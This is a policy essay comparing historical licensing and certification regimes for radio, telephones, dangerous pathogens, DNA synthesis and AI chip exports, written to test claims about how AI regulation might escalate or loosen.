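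In 1928 the commission told 164 stations to justify staying on the air, and the total number of stations fell from 732 in early 1927 to about 600 in the early 1930s. The commission also used its discretion to judge what stations broadcast. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, who promoted quack cures on his Kansas station. Brinkley built a more powerful station just across the Mexican border, and in 1934 Congress required a permit for anyone sending programmes from an American studio to a foreign station that Americans could hear.

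This is the best historical support for the critics so far. Stations ignored a weak rule, Congress replaced it with a stricter one, fewer stations survived, and a single commission decided which ones did. But historians and economists disagree about whether circumvention or lobbying explains the change.

### Chaos or lobbying?

Hoover had been assigning radio frequencies for years before 1927, and the worst interference came in the seven months after he stopped. The standard account is that interference left Congress no choice. Hazlett (2024), in *Abolish the FCC*, quotes the Supreme Court's 1969 version, which inaccurately describes private companies allocating frequencies until 1927, with chaos as the result.

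In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government could create property rights in radio frequencies and leave the rest to the market. Scarcity did not, in his view, require a government commission to allocate them, since land is scarce too and people buy and sell it. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage in which he wonders why officials rather than prices should decide whether a frequency goes to the police, a taxi firm, an oil company or a film studio keeping in touch with its stars.

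Suppose a frequency is worth $1,000 a week to a radio station and $1,500 to a taxi firm. If the station owns it, the taxi firm can offer $1,250 and both are better off. If the taxi firm owns it, the station won't offer enough to buy it. The taxi firm ends up with the frequency either way, provided that ownership rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Economists call this the Coase theorem, and Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, trace its first statement to Coase's 1959 article. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2010), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, note that the government and property owners both limit conflict between users, the government by restricting what people may do with a frequency and owners through prices.

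On Coase's view, the Radio Act of 1927 was a mistake. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the Communications Act of 1934 as a test of this view. By then Congress had watched the radio commission work for seven years and could have corrected a mistake, but it re-enacted the whole Radio Act.

Hazlett thinks the politicians and the big stations got what they wanted. In an account published by the Cato Institute, he writes that Hoover and his allies wanted more control over who broadcast and what they said, while established stations wanted to keep out competitors and supplied the phrase "public interest". According to a Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book, Hoover announced that he was giving up his powers instead of appealing the Zenith ruling. In his memoirs, Hoover complained that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made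 it hard to get a law passed.

The dates support Hazlett. The House of Representatives passed a bill for discretionary licences in March 1926, and the Senate passed its own version on 2 July, days before the acting attorney general's opinion set off the rush for frequencies. The chaos that followed cannot explain why both chambers wanted discretion, though it probably explains why they finally agreed on one bill. The court's 1923 ruling and Zenith's defiance came before both bills, however, so circumvention may have had some influence.

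Lawmakers also worried about monopoly. The act of 1927 required the commission to refuse a licence to any company that a court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. A law written purely for the biggest companies would probably not have included that rule. A market in frequencies would not have guaranteed many owners. Congress authorized auctions for some frequencies in 1993, much as Coase had suggested, and three companies now hold most of the frequencies that American mobile phones use.

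Preventing interference required some rule about who could transmit where, but Congress went further and created a commission that could weigh the merits of each station's programmes. It could instead have confirmed Hoover's power to assign frequencies, or let the courts protect whoever had used a frequency first, as an Illinois court did for a Chicago station in November 1926. Lobbying explains the commission's extra discretion better than leaks do.

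The centralization did not continue either. Broadcasting has stayed at level 3 for almost a hundred years, yet the number of licensed American radio stations has grown from about 600 to more than 15,000. Unlicensed "pirate" stations still operate. In 2020 Congress raised the maximum fine for them to $100,000 a day, without taking away anyone's licence. This intermediate regime leaks but still has a safety benefit, since most listeners can hear the station they want. Regulators can tolerate the leaks because a pirate usually spoils reception in only one part of one city, and an inspector can trace the signal.

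### Citizens Band

The United States also had a radio service, Citizens Band (CB), for people who just wanted to talk to each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the radio commission in 1934, issued the first CB licences in 1947. Suitable equipment was expensive, and by 1958 the FCC had granted only 40,000 licences, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. That year the FCC opened new channels that worked with cheaper radios. The licence was close to level 1, since almost any adult who applied could have one.

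In the 1970s truck drivers used CB radio to find fuel and warn each other about speed traps, and it then became popular with the general public. The GAO counted 1.1 million licences at the start of 1975 and 1.5 million six months later. In Detroit News' *C B Radio* (1976), an FCC commissioner reported 1,530,824 new licensees for the whole of 1975 and about 600,000 applications a month in 1976. He estimated that 12 million people were using CB legally and thought there could eventually be 50 million. AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) put the number of sets in use at 20 million.

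Many more people used CB without applying for a license. Others broke the rules by using nicknames instead of their official call signs, talking to people too far away, or adding illegal amplifiers. The commissioner admitted that the boom had taken the FCC by surprise. The agency could handle licensing and enforcement while the service was small, but once it was receiving 20,000 applications a day, it could not check who was using CB without having applied.

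The FCC mostly made the rules easier for ordinary CB users to obey, rather than cracking down as the critics' argument would predict. It cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 and then to nothing, let buyers start talking on a temporary permit, and raised the number of channels from 23 to 40. It was stricter about amplifiers, and in 1978 it banned the sale of those that worked on CB frequencies. In September 1982, *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (Mayer, 1982) reported that the FCC would stop licensing CB users as soon as President Reagan signed a "noncontroversial" bill. The licences ended in 1983.

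Mass disobedience made the CB licence nearly useless for controlling anyone, but it may not be why the FCC dropped it. The FCC kept the licence through the years when disobedience was at its height, and the encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio* points out that the fad was over by the time the licence ended. With fewer users, there was also less interference to worry about. The timing fits at least as well with the agency simply giving up paperwork that no longer achieved anything.

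The FCC kept some control. CB users had to stay on their own channels and use a radio model that the FCC had approved, with limited power. Most of the interference therefore fell on other CB users. With licences, the FCC had tried to control millions of people. The approval rule instead relied on the cooperation of radio manufacturers, of which AP counted more than 70.

### Bands without licences

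In 1985 the FCC applied the same idea to a far more useful set of frequencies. According to Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?* (2010), unlicensed transmitters had been legal since the late 1930s, but only for narrow purposes requested by particular industries. The new rules limited interference and left almost everything else to device makers.

They relied on spread spectrum, which the military had developed to resist jamming. An ordinary transmitter concentrates its signal in a narrow range of frequencies. A spread-spectrum transmitter jumps rapidly between frequencies or spreads its signal over a wide range, so that little of its power falls on any one frequency for long. A receiver set to the same pattern can reassemble the message, while other receivers pick up at most a little extra noise. Many devices can then share a band without anyone assigning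 each one a channel.

Hewlett-Packard supported the proposal but most of the industry opposed it, according to a timeline published by IEEE 802, the committee that writes technical standards for Wi-Fi. *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*, an insider's account from Marcus Spectrum Solutions, describes how the FCC's staff got around objections from existing users in 1984 by narrowing the plan to three bands already full of noise from industrial, scientific and medical equipment, including microwave ovens. Makers of cordless phones still objected because they feared that the FCC would ignore their own request for more frequencies.

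The FCC adopted the rules on 9 May 1985. They let devices transmit with up to one watt for almost any purpose but gave users no protection from interference. The FCC (2001) restated the condition for all unlicensed devices, which must not cause harmful interference to authorized services and must accept any interference they receive.

The Wi-Fi Alliance (2020), an industry group, credits the decision with paving the way for Wi-Fi, and billions of Wi-Fi devices are now in use. Manufacturers are at level 2 because they must show that each model meets the published limits, while buyers are at level 0. Nobody had forced the FCC's decision by evading its rules. Control moved down the scale because a technical standard could limit the harm more cheaply than licensing every user.

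Certifying equipment, as regulators do for Wi-Fi, could not simply replace broadcasting licences. A one-watt Wi-Fi signal fades within a short distance, so neighbours can use the same frequencies. But a 50,000-watt station fills its channel across several states however well it is built, so certifying its equipment cannot settle who gets the channel.

### The telephone monopoly

Before 1956 AT&T had a monopoly over long-distance calls, provided local service to more than 80% of American telephones, and supplied almost all the equipment its customers used. In *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit explained that AT&T had kept its equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by prohibiting customers from attaching anyone else's equipment and cutting off service to those who did.

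The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the terms of service that a telephone company files with its regulator. State regulators and then the FCC accepted it because telephones send electrical signals into a shared network. A badly made telephone might shock a repair worker, damage equipment, disrupt billing or make other people's calls worse. For equipment, AT&T was at level 5 within its own territory, although about 1,600 independent telephone companies served the rest of the country.

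The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing a call. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued at FCC hearings in 1950 that the device distorted speech, so anyone in the country might get a bad call from someone using it. The FCC agreed in 1955, but an appeals court overturned the decision a year later, ruling that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

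The FCC then told AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did no harm. AT&T changed its tariff but still banned any device that connected its network to another communication system.

That ban applied to the Carterfone, a device that a Texan named Thomas Carter had invented to link telephones with two-way radios. The operator at a radio base station put the telephone handset into a cradle, which passed sound in both directions and switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies were warning customers that they could face penalties for using one (FCC, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, 1968).

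Carter sued AT&T, and the court sent the question to the FCC. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network without absolute control over every part of it. It also warned that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In June 1968 the FCC ruled for Carter. It found that the Carterfone did no harm and that the tariff had been unlawful from the start, because it banned harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T could still keep out devices that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest.

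### AT&T's couplers

In October 1968 AT&T filed a tariff that let customers attach other firms' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T would supply and install at the customer's expense. AT&T later said in court that its planners had thought it technically feasible to set standards for the equipment instead. It did not do so because they feared an antitrust case if AT&T itself decided which rivals passed, and worried that someone might install good equipment badly. Twenty-nine parties responded to the tariff. The FCC let it take effect but said it was not approving it.

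The box, or coupler, removed most of the benefit of buying from a competitor, since a customer had to pay for the equipment and also pay AT&T for the right to connect it. It also gave AT&T a part in every sale a rival made. By 1974 nearly a hundred kinds of coupler existed, and by July 1978 about 1.16 million were in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

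After AT&T lost the right to ban devices, it replaced the ban with a requirement for safety equipment that only it could supply. AT&T therefore still controlled the connection, even though the telephone market had formally fallen from level 5 to something like level 2.

Competitors sued AT&T, and in 1981 a jury found that the company had filed the coupler tariff and opposed certification in bad faith, to keep rivals out of the market for business telephone systems. The jury awarded one of those rivals, Litton, almost $92 million. The trial court tripled the award, and the appeals court upheld it in 1983, after Litton had left the business.

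### Did outside equipment harm the network?

AT&T had a strong incentive to collect evidence of damage, but it found little. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience its users. In the Litton case, AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on actual harm for the years after 1968.

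The FCC also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. The academy concluded that outside equipment could harm the network. It thought either couplers or a properly enforced certification system would prevent this, but that a government agency, not a private company, should run any certification system.

State regulators feared that telephone companies would lose income from equipment and raise the price of local calls. In April 1973 they reported on 1,523 cases of problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that it had made telephone service worse. But those cases were weak evidence of harm unless the telephone companies' own devices had fewer problems, and five weeks later the FCC reported finding no statistically meaningful difference between the two in the same data.

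Many independent telephone companies bought equipment from outside manufacturers and connected it without couplers. Some of it was identical to equipment that AT&T's customers could connect only with a rented coupler. In 1975 the FCC found "no demonstration of network harm" from this practice, as quoted in *Glictronix Corp. v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (D.N.J. 1984). Years of use across so many companies should have revealed any serious danger.

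The danger was real, however. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no damage, but Phonemate had made a design mistake, and the machine could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that Phonemate would build into every machine, which kept the safety benefit of a coupler without a separate box.

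### Registration

In late 1975 the FCC replaced the coupler requirement with a registration programme, whose procedures and technical specifications ran to 112 pages. A manufacturer had to show that a model met the specifications, and customers could then plug in any telephone of that model. AT&T's new equipment had to pass too, so that the company could not use the rules against its competitors. Although it was called registration, the programme was certification to published standards, which is level 2 on the scale.

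The FCC took more care where the risk was greater. It left office switchboards out of the first round because wires inside a building can touch power lines. When it added them, systems without built-in protection needed an inspection after installation as well as an approved design. Manufacturers that did not want to register could keep using couplers.

Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). AT&T's companies first estimated that compliance would cost them $350 million. After the FCC simplified the rules, they cut the estimate to $94 million for the first year. The dissenting judge thought the FCC should have studied the effect on household bills before it took an "expensive, risky, uncertain,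 and largely irreversible course". He cited an estimate by state regulators that freer connection could cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980.

His objection was about who would pay for the network, not whether it would be safe. Local rates did rise in the 1980s, but so much else changed when the government broke up AT&T in 1984 that registration can explain only part of the increase, if any.

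A quarter of a century later, the FCC called the result a compromise that had worked. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) describes a market where AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had once made almost all the equipment, but where many suppliers now sold cheap telephones and products such as computer modems. The FCC was praising its own rules, but nobody disputes that the monopoly had ended. In the 1970s, the FCC had to write the standards and check the products itself because hardly anyone outside the telephone companies knew how to test a telephone. By 2000 independent laboratories could do it, and the FCC proposed to hand most of the work to industry bodies. The FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2020) confirms that private certification bodies now handle approvals.

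### When a standard can replace a gatekeeper

CB radios, Wi-Fi devices and telephones all came to be regulated in much the same way. The maker has to show that a model stays within published limits, and then anyone can buy it. This lets regulators loosen control without giving up the safety goal, because the harm depends on properties such as power, frequency and voltage, which a laboratory can measure before the product goes on sale and which stay much the same whoever uses it.

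Measurement alone did not bring competition to the telephone market. AT&T's planners knew by 1968 that standards were feasible, but AT&T had no interest in making them work. A standard that the dominant firm writes and enforces can protect its monopoly as well as a ban can. Competition came only after the FCC wrote the standards itself and required telephone companies to connect every device that met them.

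Regulators' mistakes also tended to do little harm. A company could disconnect a faulty telephone, and the damage rarely went beyond some bad calls, so it was reasonable to approve a model after a limited set of tests. Before approving a device that could do irreversible damage on its first day of use, a regulator would want much stronger evidence and might not be able to get it.

Such tests are harder to design when the danger depends on what the user intends to do. A swindler's telephone passes the same electrical tests as everyone else's. The FCC could accept that because it was protecting the network and could leave fraud to the police. Howard's objection to AI licensing is that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm. In effect, he is saying that AI has no equivalent of the electrical test. A regulator who wanted to rule out only a few specific dangers would have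 a better chance of finding such a test.

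## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA: many licence holders, no monopoly

American rules on dangerous pathogens check the people who want them and the laboratories where those people work. A regulator cannot tell by testing plague bacteria whether a sale is safe, because the same bacteria can help a scientist develop a vaccine or help a terrorist start an outbreak. By contrast, a telephone that passes its electrical tests is safe for the network whoever uses it.

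### Plague by mail order

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland supplier of microorganisms. A telephone operator there became suspicious and alerted the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Police seized the vials while the bacteria were still freeze-dried and harmless.

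At the time, people could ship pathogens within the United States without a licence or registration, and they did not have to report what they sent (National Select Agent Registry, 2013). The case against Harris rested on fraud. He got 18 months' probation and was ordered to stop saying he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's official history, *Bioterrorism*, Congress told the health department in 1996 to regulate transfers of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The rules didn't apply to a laboratory that already had an agent and never shipped it. In October 2001 someone posted four letters containing anthrax, which made 22 people ill and killed five. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that month, regulated possession for the first time. It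 barred "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and visitors from certain countries, from having these agents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. A 2002 law required laboratories to register even if they only kept a select agent.

In neither case had anyone evaded an existing restriction, although the tightening resembles the escalation that critics predict. Harris broke no rule on pathogens because there was none. The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with it legally. Ivins died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove the FBI's case. The rules tightened because of an attack, in a country already frightened by 11 September. France also adopted drastic restrictions after the American letters, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie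 du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*.

The next big revision tightened some rules and loosened others. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) records that regulators had asked whether to sort the list by risk and whether to drop some agents, and they did both. They put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and the Ebola virus, into a "Tier 1" with stricter security. They also added the SARS virus to the list and removed several other agents, including herpes B. The law requires a review every two years, so regulators regularly have to consider loosening the rules as well as tightening them.

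### What a laboratory must do

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Federal Select Agent Program for threats to people, and the Agriculture Department's inspection service runs it for threats to animals and plants. According to the programme's annual report for 2024, a university, company or public laboratory applies by listing the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records, and inspectors visit the site. An applicant that meets all the requirements gets a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. The certificate holder needs permission for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release.

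This is mostly level 2 on the scale of control, because the requirements are published and the law sets the grounds for barring a person. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, while 8,902 people had approval. Some especially risky experiments need separate permission, which is closer to level 3.

Smallpox is an exception. Dozens of laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s, but since the 1980s only two have been allowed to keep it, one in the United States and one in Russia. An outbreak traced to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer in 1978 and hastened the change to this closed group of holders (level 4). But vaccination had just eradicated the disease, so few laboratories still had a reason to keep the virus.

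### Why the number of laboratories fell

The programme's annual reports begin with 2015. Since then, the number of registered organizations has fallen by about a fifth.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 291 | 230 |
| Those supervised mainly by the CDC | 251 | 193 |
| Those supervised mainly by the Agriculture Department | 40 | 37 |
| Approved transfers of agents | 463 | 231 |

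Over the decade, 105 organizations withdrew. Regulators revoked no registrations in 2024, and the three organizations that left that year said they no longer needed to work with the agents. But a laboratory that found the rules too expensive might give the same reason.

Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*, reported an official forecast that the 2002 rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and that complying would cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. The annual reports began too late to show whether many institutions gave up their samples at that point.

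The evidence that cost was the main cause of the fall in registrations is weaker for the years since 2015. Tier 1 agents have the strictest security requirements, so rising costs should have driven out their holders first. Yet the share of registered organizations holding Tier 1 agents has stayed at about half, and was 52% in 2024. The mix of universities, companies and government laboratories has also stayed much the same, so there is no sign that one kind of institution is taking over. Transfers fell much faster than registrations, which suggests that laboratories were doing less of this work, though the paperwork may also have discouraged them from sharing samples. Declining interest in the work probably explains more of the recent fall than cost or consolidation does. The number of registered organizations rose by four in 2024.

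The rules do seem to have made research less productive. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* reviews a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted scientific papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, it fell from 26 to 17. If the other two figures had fallen only in proportion to *Klebsiella*'s, they would have been about 11 for anthrax and 9 for Ebola.

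The gap can't all be due to regulation. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and money spent in a hurry may produce fewer papers per dollar. The review also points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Restriction made the work more expensive, but the total number of papers still went up and more organizations took part.

### Ordering the DNA

Registering laboratories cannot stop someone from making an agent without a sample. Customers can send a company a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical units that make up the genetic code, and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, showed that they could make live poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available pieces of DNA. One of them called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing" (Epstein, Williams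 and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. The piece was harmless, with only 78 of the genome's 185,000 bases, but many suppliers did not check what they were selling, and the story embarrassed the industry.

Some suppliers already screened orders. Screening software compares an order with databases of genetic sequences. If the closest match is a dangerous organism, an expert looks at the order and the supplier asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones, so false alarms are common, and expert review costs money.

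In 2009 two large suppliers proposed to cut costs by replacing the experts with an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics objected that this would catch less, and the companies withdrew the plan within months. That November, five suppliers, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promised to screen sequences and customers, have an expert review possible matches, and keep records for eight years. They adopted this stricter standard without a law requiring it, even though competition can push safety standards down. The companies also had a selfish reason to act. Epstein and colleagues write that suppliers wanted to head off badly designed regulation, such as a 2004 law on smallpox that arguably also covered the virus used in the vaccine.

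In 2010 the US health department published voluntary guidance that asked suppliers to detect dangerous sequences as short as 200 units. Even scientists with federal grants did not have to follow it. The department rejected a proposal to let customers appeal refusals, because companies could already turn down orders for many reasons. For dangerous sequences, this resembles a discretionary licence (level 3), except that dozens of private companies make the decisions and a customer refused by one can try another.

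A voluntary system also lets some orders go unscreened. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the big suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that companies that screen have to compete with companies that avoid the expense.

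### From voluntary to compulsory

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House science office (OSTP) issued under President Biden's executive order on AI, made screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with grants would have to buy from suppliers that said they complied. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to screen for sequences of 200 units from April 2025 and 50 units from October 2026.

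On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and the replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it will work. Suppliers must run every order of 50 units or more through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers and report flagged orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

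The new policy certifies suppliers to published standards, which is level 2. Suppliers used to choose their own databases of dangerous sequences, but NIST will now maintain the official list, which centralizes that decision. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. Some of the demand for this comes from the industry itself. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

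Stigler would have been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large suppliers can afford regulation more easily than small ones and may benefit from it. At least two non-profit projects offer free screening software, which reduces that advantage, but a small supplier still has to pay people to check customers and investigate matches.

When Mehta and Hopkins compared national policies, Britain had only voluntary guidance, dating from October 2024. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, but it is not expected to be adopted until 2027. It would cover everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. China has no national rule, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the consortium.

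### Machines that print DNA

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so there is no order for a supplier to screen. If such machines become cheap and capable, supplier screening will be less effective. In 2004 the geneticist George Church anticipated this problem and proposed licences for the machines and their chemicals.

The American policy of 2026 builds the check into the machine instead. A new synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like the FCC's rules for telephones and CB radios, the policy regulates a few manufacturers and does not limit the number of owners. But unlike a telephone call, each synthesizer job would need an outside body's approval, so a few screening systems could control what many laboratories made with their own machines.

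The rules do not cover machines already in use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who worries that these machines could still be misused. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness to build resilience. The biologist Kevin Esvelt worries about orders for DNA sequences too short for the rules to cover. Each gap gives regulators a reason to extend the controls, as the critics would expect.

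### Has the middle level held?

The select agent rules have stayed between levels 1 and 3 for thirty years, and some agents have got past them. In 2015 the Army admitted that a laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax by mistake for years. The shipments were eventually traced to nearly 200 other laboratories. Regulators responded with stricter rules for proving that a sample is dead. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a federal notice that reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered facilities since 2003.

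People can also get dangerous pathogens from nature. Anthrax lives in soil, and laboratories reported identifying select agents 1,484 times in 2024, mostly in samples from patients, animals and the environment. American regulators leave anthrax in the ground alone, unlike the inspectors in Toner's uranium example, who end up watching every landowner. But an unregistered laboratory that finds a select agent has to register, pass it to a registered laboratory or destroy it.

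These rules are therefore an intermediate regime, but their safety benefit is hard to measure. Harris could not legally buy plague bacteria today without a registered laboratory and an FBI check. The programme reports no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. That is good evidence about accidents but not about terrorism, because few people may have attempted it. A lack of practical skill in growing and spreading pathogens may also have stopped more would-be attackers than the rules did.

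DNA screening has a much shorter record as a binding control. Its failures so far have been demonstrations by scientists and journalists, and nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a pathogen built from ordered DNA. Supporters of screening accept some gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, with the remaining gaps hard for an attacker to find and DNA still cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Nobody knows whether governments would tolerate those gaps after a deadly attack. After the anthrax letters they tightened the rules within weeks, but hundreds of laboratories kept their access. An attack with a virus built from ordered DNA would put more pressure on governments to restrict access, especially if AI had supplied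 the skill that most people lack.

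## US export controls on AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is unusually easy to restrict because the chips come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms supply nearly all the high-speed memory. All these companies use some American technology, so the US government claims authority over their products even when a chip never enters the United States.

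Control over AI chips is much looser once they leave the factory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a buyer can drive it away in a van. Many users don't need to own chips, because they can rent them over the internet.

American officials use export controls on AI chips mainly against China. They want to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese military from training and running the most capable AI models, which could help with weapons design and cyberattacks. They also want the United States to stay ahead in AI, which gives them a reason to tighten the controls even when nobody evades them.

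### Chips designed to fit the limit

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS normally refused these licences. The limit on data exchange mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

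Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a legal alternative that computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model underlying R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. But R1 is weak evidence about strict controls, because the rules had allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to Chinese customers.

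In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and regulated computing power alone. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840, far above the limit of 4,800. A second measure divides TPP by the chip's area, so that companies can't avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips instead of a large one.

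BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. It is much slower than the H100 at training but has more and faster memory, so it is good at running a trained model.

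### Transit countries and the diffusion rule

Companies in Malaysia and Singapore could still buy advanced chips without a licence. Some resold them to China, and others rented them to Chinese customers. Chinese designers also found a way to use TSMC's factories. In 2024 analysts discovered a TSMC-made processor inside an AI chip from the blacklisted company Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the processor for another Chinese firm. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise.

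A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also covered the weights of some AI models.

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France and Germany, could buy chips more or less freely. About 25 countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world fell in between, with a cap on how many chips each country could receive. The basic cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

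This step comes closer to what the critics predict than any other in the history of these controls. It would have moved most countries from free access (level 0 on the scale of control) to a discretionary licence with a quota (level 3), and let one American agency decide how much computing power most of the world's governments and companies could buy.

US officials imposed the controls partly because of leaks and partly to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Frazier argues that when governments treat AI as a security matter, they channel its development through approved institutions, and that the enormous cost of AI development favours big state-backed projects anyway. He also expects countries that can't rely on American chips to build up their own suppliers. That would leave the world with more independent producers, even if each country's AI industry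 became more centralized.

### Reversals under Trump

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The administration wanted other countries to buy American chips, and the rule hindered those sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested the rule. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, and Nvidia announced a large chip sale there the same day. BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

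Policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |
| September 2025 | Restrictions extended to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | Tighter |
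| November 2025 | That extension suspended for a year | Looser |
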